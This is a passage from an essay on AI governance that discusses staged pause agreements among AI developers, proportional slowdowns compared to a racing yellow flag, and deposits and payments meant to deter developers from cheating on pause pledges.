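Stages can depend on AI capability as well as the number of members. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want developers to prove their safety measures before they build more capable systems. This would replace one unknown target with a series of announced ones, though someone would still have to decide what counts as proof. The last stage would still be the hardest, because it depends on the states with the most to lose.

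Each developer could slow in proportion to the others, so that a small breach would bring a small response. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. The yellow flag works because everyone can see how fast the cars are moving. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the computing power it uses for research slows by only about 29 per cent. Companies would therefore have to agree whether to match computing power or speed, and outsiders would have to be able to check whichever they chose.

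A deposit can deter cheating that quick discovery alone would not. In the last row of the table on the cheater's later earnings, keeping a promise is worth 100 in today's value, while cheating for six periods and then holding a lasting lead is worth about 139. A deposit of 40 that earned interest until the pause ended would make cheating unprofitable. With discovery after one period, 25 would be enough. Companies and governments would still have to agree on who holds the money and who decides whether a promise was broken.

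*Payments to those who paused.* A refund bonus rewards people whose pledges never take effect. Here it would attract signatures but compensate nobody for a real loss, because no one would have stopped. Paying developers who paused and were then deceived would be more useful. Suppose that each of them earns 2 a period from then on, instead of the 4 it would have earned in an open race. Its loss is worth 20 today, so the cheater's deposit of 40 would cover two such developers but not three.

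The payment must not exceed the loss, or a developer would gain by being deceived. If cheating could give one company or state lasting control over the technology, both the loss and the necessary deposit might be larger than anyone could pay.
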